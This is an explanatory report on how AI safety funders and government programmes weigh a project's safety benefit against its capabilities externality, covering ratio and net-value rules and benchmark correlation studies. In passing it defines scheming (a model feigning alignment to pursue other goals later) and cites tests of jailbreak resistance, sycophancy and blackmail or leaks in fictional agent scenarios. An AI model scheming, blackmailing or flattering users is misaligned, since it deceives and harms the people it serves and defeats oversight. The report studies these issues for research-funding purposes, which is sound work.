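# How AI safety funders screen out research that advances AI capabilities

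## Why a safety funder might refuse research on how AI systems learn

AI safety funders are charities, pooled funds and government bodies that pay for research meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Much of that research concerns neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. A network acquires its abilities through training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the network predicts its training data well. Engineers choose the training procedure but not what the network learns from it, so many safety researchers want to study the learning itself. Companies that build AI want the same knowledge because it may help them make networks learn faster. A safety funder therefore has to consider whether funding some proposals would also speed up the AI development it is worried about.

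A funder might receive a proposal to predict when a new ability will appear during a language model's training. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, usually falls smoothly, but particular abilities can appear within a short stretch of training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in Pythia, a public family of language models with copies saved at many points in training. They used five sizes of model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each size from different random starting points. In each run, they looked for the first saved copy that could continue a repeated string of text. All ten runs at the two largest sizes gained this ability, though at different points in training, while some runs at smaller sizes never did. The researchers then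 took attention patterns (the weights that a model places on earlier words when it predicts the next one) from the copy saved just after the ability appeared and put them into the copy saved just before. Replacing the patterns in 16 of the model's attention components restored most of the missing ability.

If a dangerous ability has an internal forerunner of this kind, a developer could watch for it and add safeguards before the ability appears. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to build such an alarm. He trained 30 very small models on an artificial language and monitored a component that attends to the immediately preceding word, which forms before the model can copy sequences from earlier in its text. The alarm went off a median of 975 training steps before the copying ability appeared, about 15% of the run. An alarm based on the loss ranked the runs just as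 well but gave only 50 steps of warning. In a second language, where the component was useful for other purposes, the simple alarm also went off in all ten runs that Howe had designed so that the ability could never form. Combining it with a sign from the model's behaviour eliminated these false alarms. The study is a single-author preprint on toy models, and its method requires a known forerunner, which researchers don't have for most of the abilities that worry them.

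The same findings could help developers build more capable systems. A developer training several models could keep the runs that show the warning signal first and stop the slower ones. In Howe's experiments the signal appeared about 84% of the way to the ability, so this would save roughly the last sixth of the training time before the ability emerges. A safety team would have only that same period to act on the warning. Baherwani and colleagues describe a larger potential gain. When they biased a small model towards the correct attention pattern in a synthetic task, it learned the task almost at once, and a different architecture found the pattern far more efficiently than the standard one. They suggest that better datasets and architectures could remove "a key bottleneck in the emergence of capabilities" and make scaling more efficient. The architectural gain comes from one synthetic task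 and may not carry over to large models. But a reviewer who discounts the harm for that reason should also discount the safety benefit, and can then only guess at both.

### What such proposals study

*Training dynamics* means how a network's behaviour and internal structure change during training. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that language models learn words in an order that mostly follows how often the words occur in the data. They expect that comparing copies of a model saved during training will help predict later abilities and failures, and guide changes to the training itself. They also describe a study with a clear safety use, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered data and showed that filtering could remove knowledge of proxies for biologically hazardous capabilities.

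A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, data and computing power. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text, and the other five symbols are constants that researchers fit to cheap, small runs. A developer can use the formula to decide how to split a budget between a bigger model and more text. A safety researcher can use it to estimate how good the next model will be, though only roughly, since a smooth curve for the loss does not give the moment at which a particular ability appears.

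*Inductive bias* is the tendency of a training process to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose two networks would score perfectly in training, one because it does what its developers want and the other because it pretends to in order to pursue some other goal later (safety researchers call this scheming). Because their scores are the same, the inductive bias determines which one the developer gets. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research asked for theoretical work on inductive bias, including how likely scheming is to arise. But a theory of why networks generalise well would also interest anyone who trains them.

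*Singular learning theory* is a mathematical theory of learning that researchers use to study stages in the training of neural networks. In the account given in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), those stages come from a competition between fit to the data and the complexity of the solution. For an idealised learner the balance is approximately

F(w) ≈ L_n(w) + λ(w) log n

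where w is a setting of the parameters, L_n(w) its total loss over n training examples, and λ(w) a measure of complexity, the local learning coefficient. The learner favours whichever solution has the lower F. An invented example shows how a stage arises. Let a simple solution lose 0.50 per example with λ = 10, and a complicated one lose 0.49 with λ = 50. The simple one wins while data are scarce, because complexity is expensive relative to the small gain in fit. Past about 43,000 examples the complicated one wins, and the learner should switch abruptly. Real networks do not learn by this idealised process, so researchers treat such switches as predictions to test on networks trained in the ordinary way.

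### Externalities and differential benefit

*Capabilities research* is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more able or cheaper to train. Few applicants to a safety fund propose that outright. The harder case is a *capabilities externality*, the unintended help that a safety project gives to building more capable AI. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) give the example of a researcher who wants to raise a model's score on a safety measure. The researcher could change only what the measure tracks, or could make the whole model more intelligent, which would raise the safety score along with the model's other abilities. They consider the second approach a mixed blessing, because a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage.

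Hendrycks and Mazeika take their examples from well-regarded safety work. Training a language model on its users' preferences makes it smarter, because users prefer smarter models, even though the training looks like teaching human values. Work on truthfulness can also advance capabilities, because part of being truthful is being accurate, which is a general capability. Honesty is a narrower target. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities. This report uses *differential safety benefit* to mean how much a project advances safety compared with how much it advances capabilities. They propose measuring both by experiment, which is one of several ways to estimate the benefit.

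Research on how networks learn is hard to assess under this scheme. A new training method produces a model whose scores can be compared with the old model's, but a theory or forecast may produce no new model, and its effect on capabilities depends on how other people later use it. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that some long-term safety problems cannot be studied without advancing capabilities. They answer that plenty of neglected safety problems remain, and that safety researchers can leave capabilities to the rest of the field and use the results when they come. This is good advice for a funder choosing among equally promising proposals, but it is less convincing when a question has no close substitute, such as whether ordinary training tends to produce schemers.

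### The idea of differential progress

This reasoning is older than the present funders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to that paper. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology before the means of attack.

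In the same passage, Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting, because he thought it would help with other risks and its own dangers would have to be faced at some point anyway. So a funder cannot tell from the principle alone whether to promote AI research or hold it back. In a 2012 chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea from technologies to knowledge, calling it differential intellectual progress, and argued that work on AI safety should outpace work on AI capability. Most safety funders now draw the same line between safety and capability work.

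Sandbrink and colleagues later turned the idea into advice for institutions. Their working paper *Differential technology development* (2022) addresses philanthropic research funders as well as governments, and adds low-risk substitutes, such as low-emission energy, to the list of technologies worth advancing early. The advice assumes that someone can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, both of which the team found possible "sometimes". The peer-reviewed successor, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renamed the principle but kept that finding. For basic research on learning, foreseeing the effects is the harder condition to meet, because the uses are several steps removed from the funded work.

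One objection is that refusing to fund research will not stop a technology that others want. *Differential technological development*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes at length from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which takes up this objection. Bostrom conjectured that unless research effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology allows. Even if he is right, the principle still holds, because the order and timing of technologies can still matter. But a single funding decision would matter less. A grant's *counterfactual effect* is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a company would have worked out the same scaling law six months later, refusing the grant delays that law by six months at most.

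### Three ways to screen

One way funders apply these ideas is through an *exclusion rule*, a published statement that they will not fund a certain kind of work. For example, a funder might refuse projects that make models safer only by making them better at everything. Applicants proposing a forecasting study could read the rule to learn what they had to argue, and an outsider could check their argument against it.

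A *scope rule* is a published statement of what a funder will support, which implicitly excludes everything else. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, marking its favourites with a star and those held to a higher standard with a dagger. The theoretical study of inductive biases had neither mark. Scaling laws had no heading of their own, and the omission alone doesn't show whether staff thought such work dangerous, unpromising or merely unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity is plausible, since they acknowledged that the list leaned towards areas their evaluators knew. They also expected to fund some work outside the list, so a scope rule does not necessarily exclude everything it omits.

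When no published rule settles a case, funders rely on the *reviewer's discretion*. A reviewer can consider things that a list of topics can't capture, such as whether the applicants will publish everything or who is likely to use the results first. However, two reviewers may disagree about the same proposal, and outsiders usually see only the awards and whatever a reviewer chooses to explain. Every funder uses some discretion, and funders differ mainly in how much they settle in writing beforehand.

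### The funders

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), so older documents use the former name. It has directed more than $4 billion across all its causes since 2014. Most of that came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, though it now also pools money from other donors. Technical AI safety is a small part of the total. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight at around $12 million; Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder. For its 2025 call alone, the funder expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months. Coefficient Giving relies heavily on scope rules for this kind of research.

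The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations through Effective Altruism Funds, a grantmaking platform, and makes many of its grants to individuals and small teams. Its fund managers evaluate and vote on applications, and have wide discretion.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In each round, several recommenders evaluate the applications, and a procedure called the S-process turns their valuations into proposed grants. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists totals of about $2 million for the last quarter of 2019, $42 million for the two rounds of 2023 and $24 million for the two main rounds of 2024. The 2023 figure includes $9.6 million that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised. The fund opened another round in 2025 and began offering some of its money as pledges to match other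 people's donations.

Governments rely more on written terms. In the United States, the National Science Foundation, the federal agency for basic research, opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with Open Philanthropy in 2023. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, leads the Alignment Project, which started in 2025 with £15 million and offers grants and computing power. According to Transformer, the project's backers include Anthropic, which develops frontier models. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a separate British funder of ambitious research, belongs to the same coalition. In 2024 it announced a larger programme, the £59 million Safeguarded AI.

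## How differential safety benefit can be estimated

A reviewer who has judged a project's safety benefit and its capabilities externality still needs a rule for combining them. Let s be the gain to safety and c the gain to capabilities. One rule ranks projects by the ratio s/c, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest with their safety-capabilities ratio. The other ranks them by net value:

V = s − w·c

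where w is the harm done by one unit of capabilities gain, measured in units of safety. Here c counts only the counterfactual effect.

### Ratio and net value

In an invented example, project A has s = 2 and c = 0.5, and project B has s = 1 and c = 0.1. The ratio rule ranks B first because its ratio is 10 and A's is 4, however harmful the reviewer thinks more capable AI would be. Under the net rule, the order depends on w.

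| Harm per unit of capabilities (w) | Net value of A | Net value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

A ranks above B when w is below 2.5. When w exceeds 4, A does more harm than good, so a funder should refuse it even if it has money left over. B remains worth funding until w reaches 10.

Reviewers can therefore agree on every fact about A and B and still disagree about what to fund. A reviewer who sets w at 1 will want to fund A, while one who sets it at 5 will want to prevent A altogether. Their estimates of w depend on how soon they expect dangerous AI, whether they think anyone would make good use of a few months' delay, and how much they expect stronger models to help safety research. Neither project will produce evidence on these questions. Someone who agrees with Bostrom's 2002 view that superintelligence is worth promoting might even count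 c in a project's favour by giving w a negative value, which the ratio rule cannot represent.

The ratio is still useful for a yes-or-no decision. Net value is positive exactly when s/c is greater than w, so a reviewer who has settled on w can treat it as the minimum acceptable ratio. It works badly as a ranking because it ignores size. A tiny project with s = 0.01 and c = 0.0001 has a ratio of 100 and would come ahead of both A and B while achieving almost nothing. (A funder short of money should also divide V by the cost. At w = 1, B is the better buy if it costs half as much as A.)

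Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to demonstrate a reduction in total risk, so they seem to want the ratio as a means to something closer to net value. They also suggest a more cautious policy of avoiding capabilities externalities altogether, which amounts to giving w a very high value in the formula.

The counterfactual adjustment can reverse a ranking by itself. If companies would soon have produced four-fifths of A's capabilities gain without the grant, A's c falls to 0.1, the same as B's, and A is better at every value of w. But a reviewer should adjust s in the same way. If another safety funder would have paid for A, the net value of this funder's grant falls towards zero, even though the ratio stays at 4, because the grant adds little safety and little capability.

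### The X-risk checklist

In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika also published a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, that researchers can fill in about their own work. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) Seven of its 15 questions call for written answers and eight are tick boxes. In the written part, researchers explain how the work reduces risk, describe a future in which it could prevent a sudden large loss of life, and name some way in which it might hasten general capabilities. Three of the tick boxes bear directly on research into how networks learn:

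- Question 5 is about fragile results, meaning findings that rest on strong theoretical assumptions, that nobody has demonstrated on leading models, or that depend heavily on the training settings.
- Question 12 is about help to general goals of AI research. The list of goals includes efficiency, scalability and optimisation.
- Question 14 is about safety gains that accompany or result from progress in other capabilities, or in the study of AI.

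A proposal in singular learning theory would probably get all three ticks, because its predictions come from an idealised learner, a good theory of learning would help people who design training procedures, and the project is plainly a study of AI. The forecasting experiments on toy models described earlier would do about the same. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer is decisive, and they give the questions no weights, so a reviewer can't turn the ticks into a score. Question 14 seems too broad to separate good proposals from bad ones, because much safety research advances the study of AI.

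One of their completed examples covers adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately corrupted inputs so that it learns to withstand them. The method lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs and required more computation for training, so it is hard to see as disguised capabilities research. Another example covers Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To speed up its experiments, the team modified a popular software library so that GPT-2, an early language model, generated text more efficiently. This is listed on the sheet as a contribution to capabilities research, but question 12 is unticked on the grounds that other tools already gave similar speedups.

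That counterfactual argument is probably sound. But Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote the Jiminy Cricket paper, so they had a motive to find such an argument, and grant applicants have a stronger one. A funder that used the sheet would want someone other than the applicant to check the answers.

### Correlating safety tests with capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer to assess differential safety benefit by measurement rather than argument. They plotted image classifiers' accuracy against their performance at anomaly detection, which is identifying inputs unlike the training data. More accurate classifiers were generally better at detecting anomalies, so a new method counts as differential progress only if it detects them better than its accuracy would predict.

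Both men then joined a larger study of the same kind. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether common safety benchmarks (standard tests on which researchers compare models) measure anything different from general capability. Their title is their word for presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. The method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on a set of capability benchmarks in a matrix B, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and put every column on the same scale.
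2. Find the direction along which the models differ most, the first principal component PC₁. A model's capabilities score is its entry in B·PC₁.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and compute the Spearman correlation between the rankings. It is 100% if the order is identical and −100% if it is reversed.

The main results came from 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The first component accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores. A correlation below 40% counted as low, while the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

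| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| RMS calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
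| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour throughout, so the negative figures mean that more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with general capability and with the computing power used in training. They also found that verbal arguments predicted the correlations poorly. For instance, researchers had justified jailbreak tests and older tests of robustness to altered text in similar terms, but only scores on the older tests correlated with capability.

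For a funder, these figures mostly concern s. If a benchmark rises with general capability, the next generation of models will probably do better on it whether or not anyone funds the proposed work, so the counterfactual safety gain is small. The accompanying post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, therefore advises: "Focus on safety problems that aren't solved with scale." Ren and colleagues also warn that researchers have an incentive to describe capabilities work as safety work in grant applications.

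The correlations provide much less information about c, because they compare finished models, while a funder has to judge a proposed change to a model. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches the facts, illustrates this. It is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across language models it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, which makes it look like a capability test. But a researcher can legitimately use it to compare two calibration methods on a single model, as Ren and colleagues accept. They object that researchers rarely keep to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, because the easiest way to improve the score is to use a better model. They also acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a useless test could have one.

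### Later tests of the correlations

The chat models in that study included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are now far behind the leading systems, so its exact figures are out of date. Its general finding has held up in part. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. Benchmarks meant to test ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and whether they avoid refusing harmless ones, were exceptions. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative, so more capable models did worse. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

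Desai and colleagues also studied what makes two benchmarks rank models alike, using tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. When they separated tests graded by a language model from the rest, a shared grading method strongly predicted similar rankings, but a shared subject did not. A safety test may therefore look independent of capability partly because of how researchers grade it. This makes a low correlation weaker evidence that the test measures a distinct safety property, and a funder can't fix the problem by asking applicants to report the correlation.

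Small samples are another difficulty. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four tests of AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Across seven models, recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks appeared to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 2024 study's sample of 26 chat models is also small. Even if the models were independent, which models from the same family are not, a correlation would have to reach about 0.39 to differ from zero at the usual 5% level. Several of that study's weaker correlations may therefore be noise, but the sample size does not cast doubt on its high ones.

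The audit gives only mixed support to the idea that more capable models are safer. Wang and colleagues measured capability with two tests of knowledge. Scores on these tests had correlations of +0.60 with success at ordinary agent tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When the researchers added newer models, the last two correlations changed to −0.16 and +0.34, with wide margins of error. Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety between developers. This suggests that developers' choices affect safety separately from capability, but the audit doesn't identify which choices.

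*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how models apply human rights to people's lives, provides a narrower example from this month. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 points and lowered the harm score, on which higher is safer, by 0.09. Moving from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the capability score by 0.61 and the harm score by 0.11. On this benchmark, at least, a safety project would do more than bring forward gains that the next model would have made anyway.

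### Proposals that have no benchmark

These methods help little in assessing a theory of how networks learn. A capabilities correlation requires a test on which many finished models have scores, and a theorem about inductive bias has no such scores. A method for forecasting when an ability will appear has none either. A researcher can measure how much warning the method gives, but that doesn't produce a ranking of models to compare with their ranking by capability. Ren and colleagues left out transparency research and other areas without well-established benchmarks. A reviewer shouldn't count the missing correlation against a theory proposal, or treat the proposal as if it had passed the test.

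What the reviewer has to estimate instead is a chain of events. Suppose a proposed scaling law has a 30% chance of success, a developer would use a successful one with 50% probability, the gain would then be 4 units, and a quarter of that gain is counterfactual because others would find the law later. These numbers are invented too. They give

c = 0.3 × 0.5 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.15

If every factor could be double or half its estimate, c could range from about 0.009 to 2.4. With s = 1, the project would become harmful at a w of about 107 in the best case and 0.4 in the worst. These extremes are unlikely because errors will often partly cancel, but s is estimated from a similar chain of factors, so it is also uncertain. Given this uncertainty, whether the reviewer has written down the factors, so that a colleague can see which one they disagree about, may matter more than the choice between the ratio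 and the net rule.

Drawing on the study of industrial accidents, Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety also depends on diffuse factors such as better monitoring tools, standards and a field's habits. Requiring a direct path from a theory to a prevented accident would therefore exclude useful work. A theory of training could well improve safety indirectly. But reviewers who count that benefit should also count the theory's indirect help to developers, because a reviewer who counts indirect benefits but only direct harms will approve almost anything.

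### The tenfold guess

One shortcut is to assume that accidental help is much weaker than deliberate help. In a public comment thread in 2023, a Long-Term Future Fund manager guessed that targeted, non-foundational research is probably ten times as effective as incidentally related research. The manager, who then worked at ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, was unsure of the exact multiplier and gave no measurements. The guess rested on an impression that people from the safety community who had advanced capabilities had mostly been trying to. Applied work on training models from human feedback was a disputed exception.

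Reviewers can use the guess to estimate c. If an equally good team aiming at capabilities would achieve a capabilities gain of k, a safety team that helps only by accident would achieve about k/10. Suppose the reviewer of project A had put c at 0.5 by imagining a team trying to build a better model. The corrected figure is 0.05, and A becomes harmful only when w exceeds 40 instead of 4. If the same mistake had inflated B's figure, its c falls to 0.01, and A now ranks first until w reaches 25. The ratios rise to 40 for A and 100 for B, so B still ranks first under the ratio rule. The correction applies only to estimates made this way, because a reviewer who had already estimated what the safety team would contribute by accident would be discounting twice by dividing by ten.

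The discount is doubtful for foundational work, which the manager excepted. The reasoning depends on safety and capabilities researchers working on different problems, so that a result made for one is a poor fit for the other. But research on training dynamics often studies what developers want to improve. Baherwani and colleagues, for example, found the training speedup described earlier while trying to explain why abilities appear when they do. A developer would still have to do targeted work to make that speedup useful in a large model, so the discount may not vanish entirely. But nobody has shown that it is anywhere near a factor of ten, and its size can determine whether a project's estimated value is positive or negative. If w is 10, project A is worth 1.5 with the full discount and −3 with none.

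Foundational work may not be targeted at safety either. If a general theory of learning helps safety only incidentally, the reviewer has to divide s by ten as well as c. Project A then has s = 0.2 and c = 0.05, and it becomes harmful above w = 4, the same threshold as before the discounts. To justify discounting c alone, applicants would need to include the targeted safety step in the project, for example by using their theory to predict which training methods produce scheming and then testing the prediction. Even then, once they publish, a developer with far more staff can take the targeted step towards capabilities, and the reviewer has to guess how likely that is.

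## Rules and scoring in government programmes

A funder can avoid much of this guesswork by writing terms that don't require reviewers to estimate how much a project would help people build more capable AI. Three government programmes for AI safety research, one in the United States and two in Britain, published terms of this kind. One restricted what counted as a safety benefit, another chose projects by topic and quality, and the third set conditions on the organisation that would do the work.

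### NSF's exclusion rule

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in February 2023 and has since archived the call. A learning-enabled system, such as a self-driving car, has a part that learns from data. The agency planned to spend $20 million on about 18 grants over two years. Applicants could request up to $800,000 for a "Foundation" project or up to $1.5 million for a "Synergy" project.

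The full call, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), starts from the principle that safety takes more than better accuracy, efficiency and scalability. Systems must also withstand extreme events, and people need ways to notice when they behave unsafely. The agency turned this principle into four exclusions. It would not fund proposals that

- apply existing machine-learning methods without considering safety characteristics such as robustness or rare but severe failures;
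- study learning-enabled systems without also focusing on their safety;
- make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect" of better results on measures "unrelated to safety", such as accuracy on standard tasks;
- secure systems against adversaries.

The downstream-effect clause resembles Hendrycks and Mazeika's warning about making a model safer by making it better at everything. But the clause restricts only the kind of safety benefit an applicant can claim, not the size of the capabilities gain. For example, one team might want to make a car's vision system more accurate on a standard test, so that it misreads fewer road signs, while another wants the system to recognise unfamiliar scenes and hand control back to the driver. The clause excludes the accuracy project and admits the handover project. It would still admit the second project if the new method also halved the cost of training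 any vision system, because the safety benefit would not come from that saving. A reviewer who subtracted w·c, with a high w, might refuse both projects.

The clause probably still keeps out much capabilities research, since a project that improves safety through general performance will usually have a large c. The exclusion of adversarial work is less helpful. NSF gave no reason for it, and capabilities research is unlikely to be disguised as adversarial training, which is one of Hendrycks and Mazeika's worked examples. NSF also listed ways to improve a model's performance by directly adapting its internal logic among the methods that safety might require, so it did not oppose better performance as such.

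Reviewers also had to interpret the words "primarily" and "unrelated to safety". An applicant with a more accurate medical diagnosis tool could argue that accuracy is a safety measure when mistakes injure patients. The call has no test for settling such an argument.

### What an NSF applicant had to show

Applicants had 15 pages to describe their project, and NSF returned a proposal without review if it lacked any of four labelled sections:

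- Under "Components", applicants described the parts of the system and explained why these suited the system under study.
- Under "Rationale", they explained in plain language what safety would mean for the whole system and why the system needed it. They could define safety mathematically, with error bounds, or by experiment.
- Under "Safety Plan", they stated the conditions under which the system would be safe and offered an automated or partly automated way of establishing how safe it was.
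- Under "Validation", they planned tests through simulation, prototypes and work with a real system, which could be a scaled-down one. Synergy projects had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

A study like Howe's, which forecast when a small model would learn to copy sequences, would fit these headings only in part. The applicants might promise that in 95% of runs an alarm would sound at least 500 training steps before the ability appears. Under "Safety Plan" they would have to assume that the ability's forerunner has no other use in the training data, because Howe's simple alarm gave false warnings where it did. Validation would be easy on models this small, but the rationale would be harder to write because the agency wanted assurance about a whole system in its operating environment, which an alarm during training does not give. A theorem about inductive bias would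 face the same objection unless the applicants could derive from it a safety property they could check on a real network.

These requirements were probably a bigger obstacle to research on how networks learn than the exclusions were. They would have kept out a purely theoretical proposal even if it had no possible use to a developer. Some of this research could still qualify, because the agency counted safe generalisation to unfamiliar domains as a form of safety and accepted work on general-purpose models that others might later apply in many fields.

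A programme officer and usually three to ten outside experts reviewed each proposal. They applied the four programme-specific criteria and the two that NSF uses for all research, intellectual merit and broader impacts. The agency's examples of broader impacts include greater American economic competitiveness and more partnerships between universities and industry. A reviewer could therefore credit an applicant with effects that a funder worried about faster AI development would consider harmful.

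Open Philanthropy and its main backer, Good Ventures, helped pay for the programme. NSF required grantees to acknowledge funds from both, though the call doesn't give their share of the $20 million. Both funders could observe the review and read panel summaries and reviews without the reviewers' names. NSF ran the review, made the decisions and barred the funders' employees from taking part in proposals. Any influence the funders had on the choice of projects probably came mainly through the terms agreed beforehand.

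NSF's announcement of the first awards listed 11 projects worth $10.9 million, or about $1 million each. Most of them deal with robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. One team, at Princeton, would build a supervisor that monitors autonomous robots and intervenes when necessary, and another, at the University of Virginia, would test self-driving software against rare but realistic scenarios. Two projects address AI that generates content: a Harvard team would seek theoretical assurances that such systems keep to their intended behaviour, and a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois would write algorithms to verify and enforce safety constraints.

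None of the 11 summaries mentions scaling laws or how abilities form during training. The reason could be the rules, the reviewers' preferences or a lack of such proposals. The agency shares the text of each review only with the applicant, so outsiders can't tell how often the downstream-effect clause decided a case.

### The Alignment Project's procedure

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems act as people intend and keeping them under human control. Its first round opened on 30 July 2025, with grants typically between £50,000 and £1 million. The steps below come from the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), which contains its answers to applicants.

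1. Applicants complete an eligibility statement. They confirm that they belong to an academic institution, non-profit or company, that they have authority to apply, and that they will supply information for due diligence. These checks cover legal registration, fraud risk and financial viability.
2. They submit an expression of interest. It includes up to 500 words on the research problem, up to 500 on deliverables and timing and up to 200 on the budget. Applicants also list their five most relevant earlier outputs and choose the part of the institute's research agenda that their proposal mostly addresses.
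3. Research sponsors, who are experts assigned by the institute, review the eligible expressions of interest against five criteria.
4. Each shortlisted applicant works with a sponsor for three or four weeks to turn the idea into a full proposal with a detailed budget.
5. A panel assesses the full proposals. The institute keeps sponsors off this panel so that they can't argue for projects they helped to write.
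6. A selection board makes the final decision. Any funder in the coalition behind the project may also review and score applications by its own criteria.

The quality review in step 3 seems to have been the most selective, but the timetable allowed only one week between the deadline for expressions of interest, 10 September, and the announcement of the shortlist. A reviewer who wanted to judge whether a project might also advance AI capabilities would have had only a page or two of text to read.

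Sponsors had more opportunity to intervene, since one who was worried about a project could have suggested dropping an experiment or delaying publication of a result. The UK AI Security Institute said sponsors would advise on "potential risks", but it listed these between research methods and feasibility, which suggests that it meant risks to the project's success.

### Five criteria and no capabilities question

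An application had to pass all five of the criteria in the UK AI Security Institute's guidance.

| Criterion | What reviewers looked for |
|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the project's objectives, and preferably its research agenda |
| Feasibility | Clear methods and a realistic timetable and budget, with plans for dealing with risks |
| Innovation | A new approach that goes beyond small improvements to existing work |
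| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a way for others to learn of them or use them, with attention to the needs of industry or regulators |
| Team | Relevant expertise, a good track record and a justified budget |

None of these criteria concerns whether a project could advance AI capabilities, and the expression-of-interest form has no question about this. The institute's 23 pages of answers to applicants don't cover it either, although they include details as specific as PhD students' employment contracts. The template for the full proposal, which the institute supplied separately through its application portal, could have included such a question.

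Innovation and actionability can increase a project's capabilities gain as well as its safety gain. In the chain of events used earlier to estimate c, the gain depends partly on whether anyone uses the result and whether others would have found it anyway. Actionable research is more likely to be used, and innovative research is less likely to duplicate work already under way. A scaling law that companies would readily adopt could therefore score well on both criteria. Only relevance might count against it, if a reviewer asked why the work belonged in an alignment programme.

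The UK AI Security Institute also left control of results to individual agreements, telling applicants that any restrictions on publication would depend on the project and who was paying for it, with extra considerations for projects backed by venture capital. Recipients own the intellectual property they create, but the Alignment Project receives a royalty-free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. When an applicant asked whether the institute wanted only "defenses", it said that projects investigating new threats are admissible if they are relevant to safety.

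Despite the missing question, reviewers could have raised capabilities under relevance, and a funder in the coalition could have screened for them using its own criteria. The coalition includes governments, charities, investors and AI companies, which may well disagree about how much harm a given gain in capabilities does. But the institute's guidance doesn't give each funder's criteria, so applicants could not know whether any funder would ask for an argument about externalities.

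### What the agenda invites on learning theory

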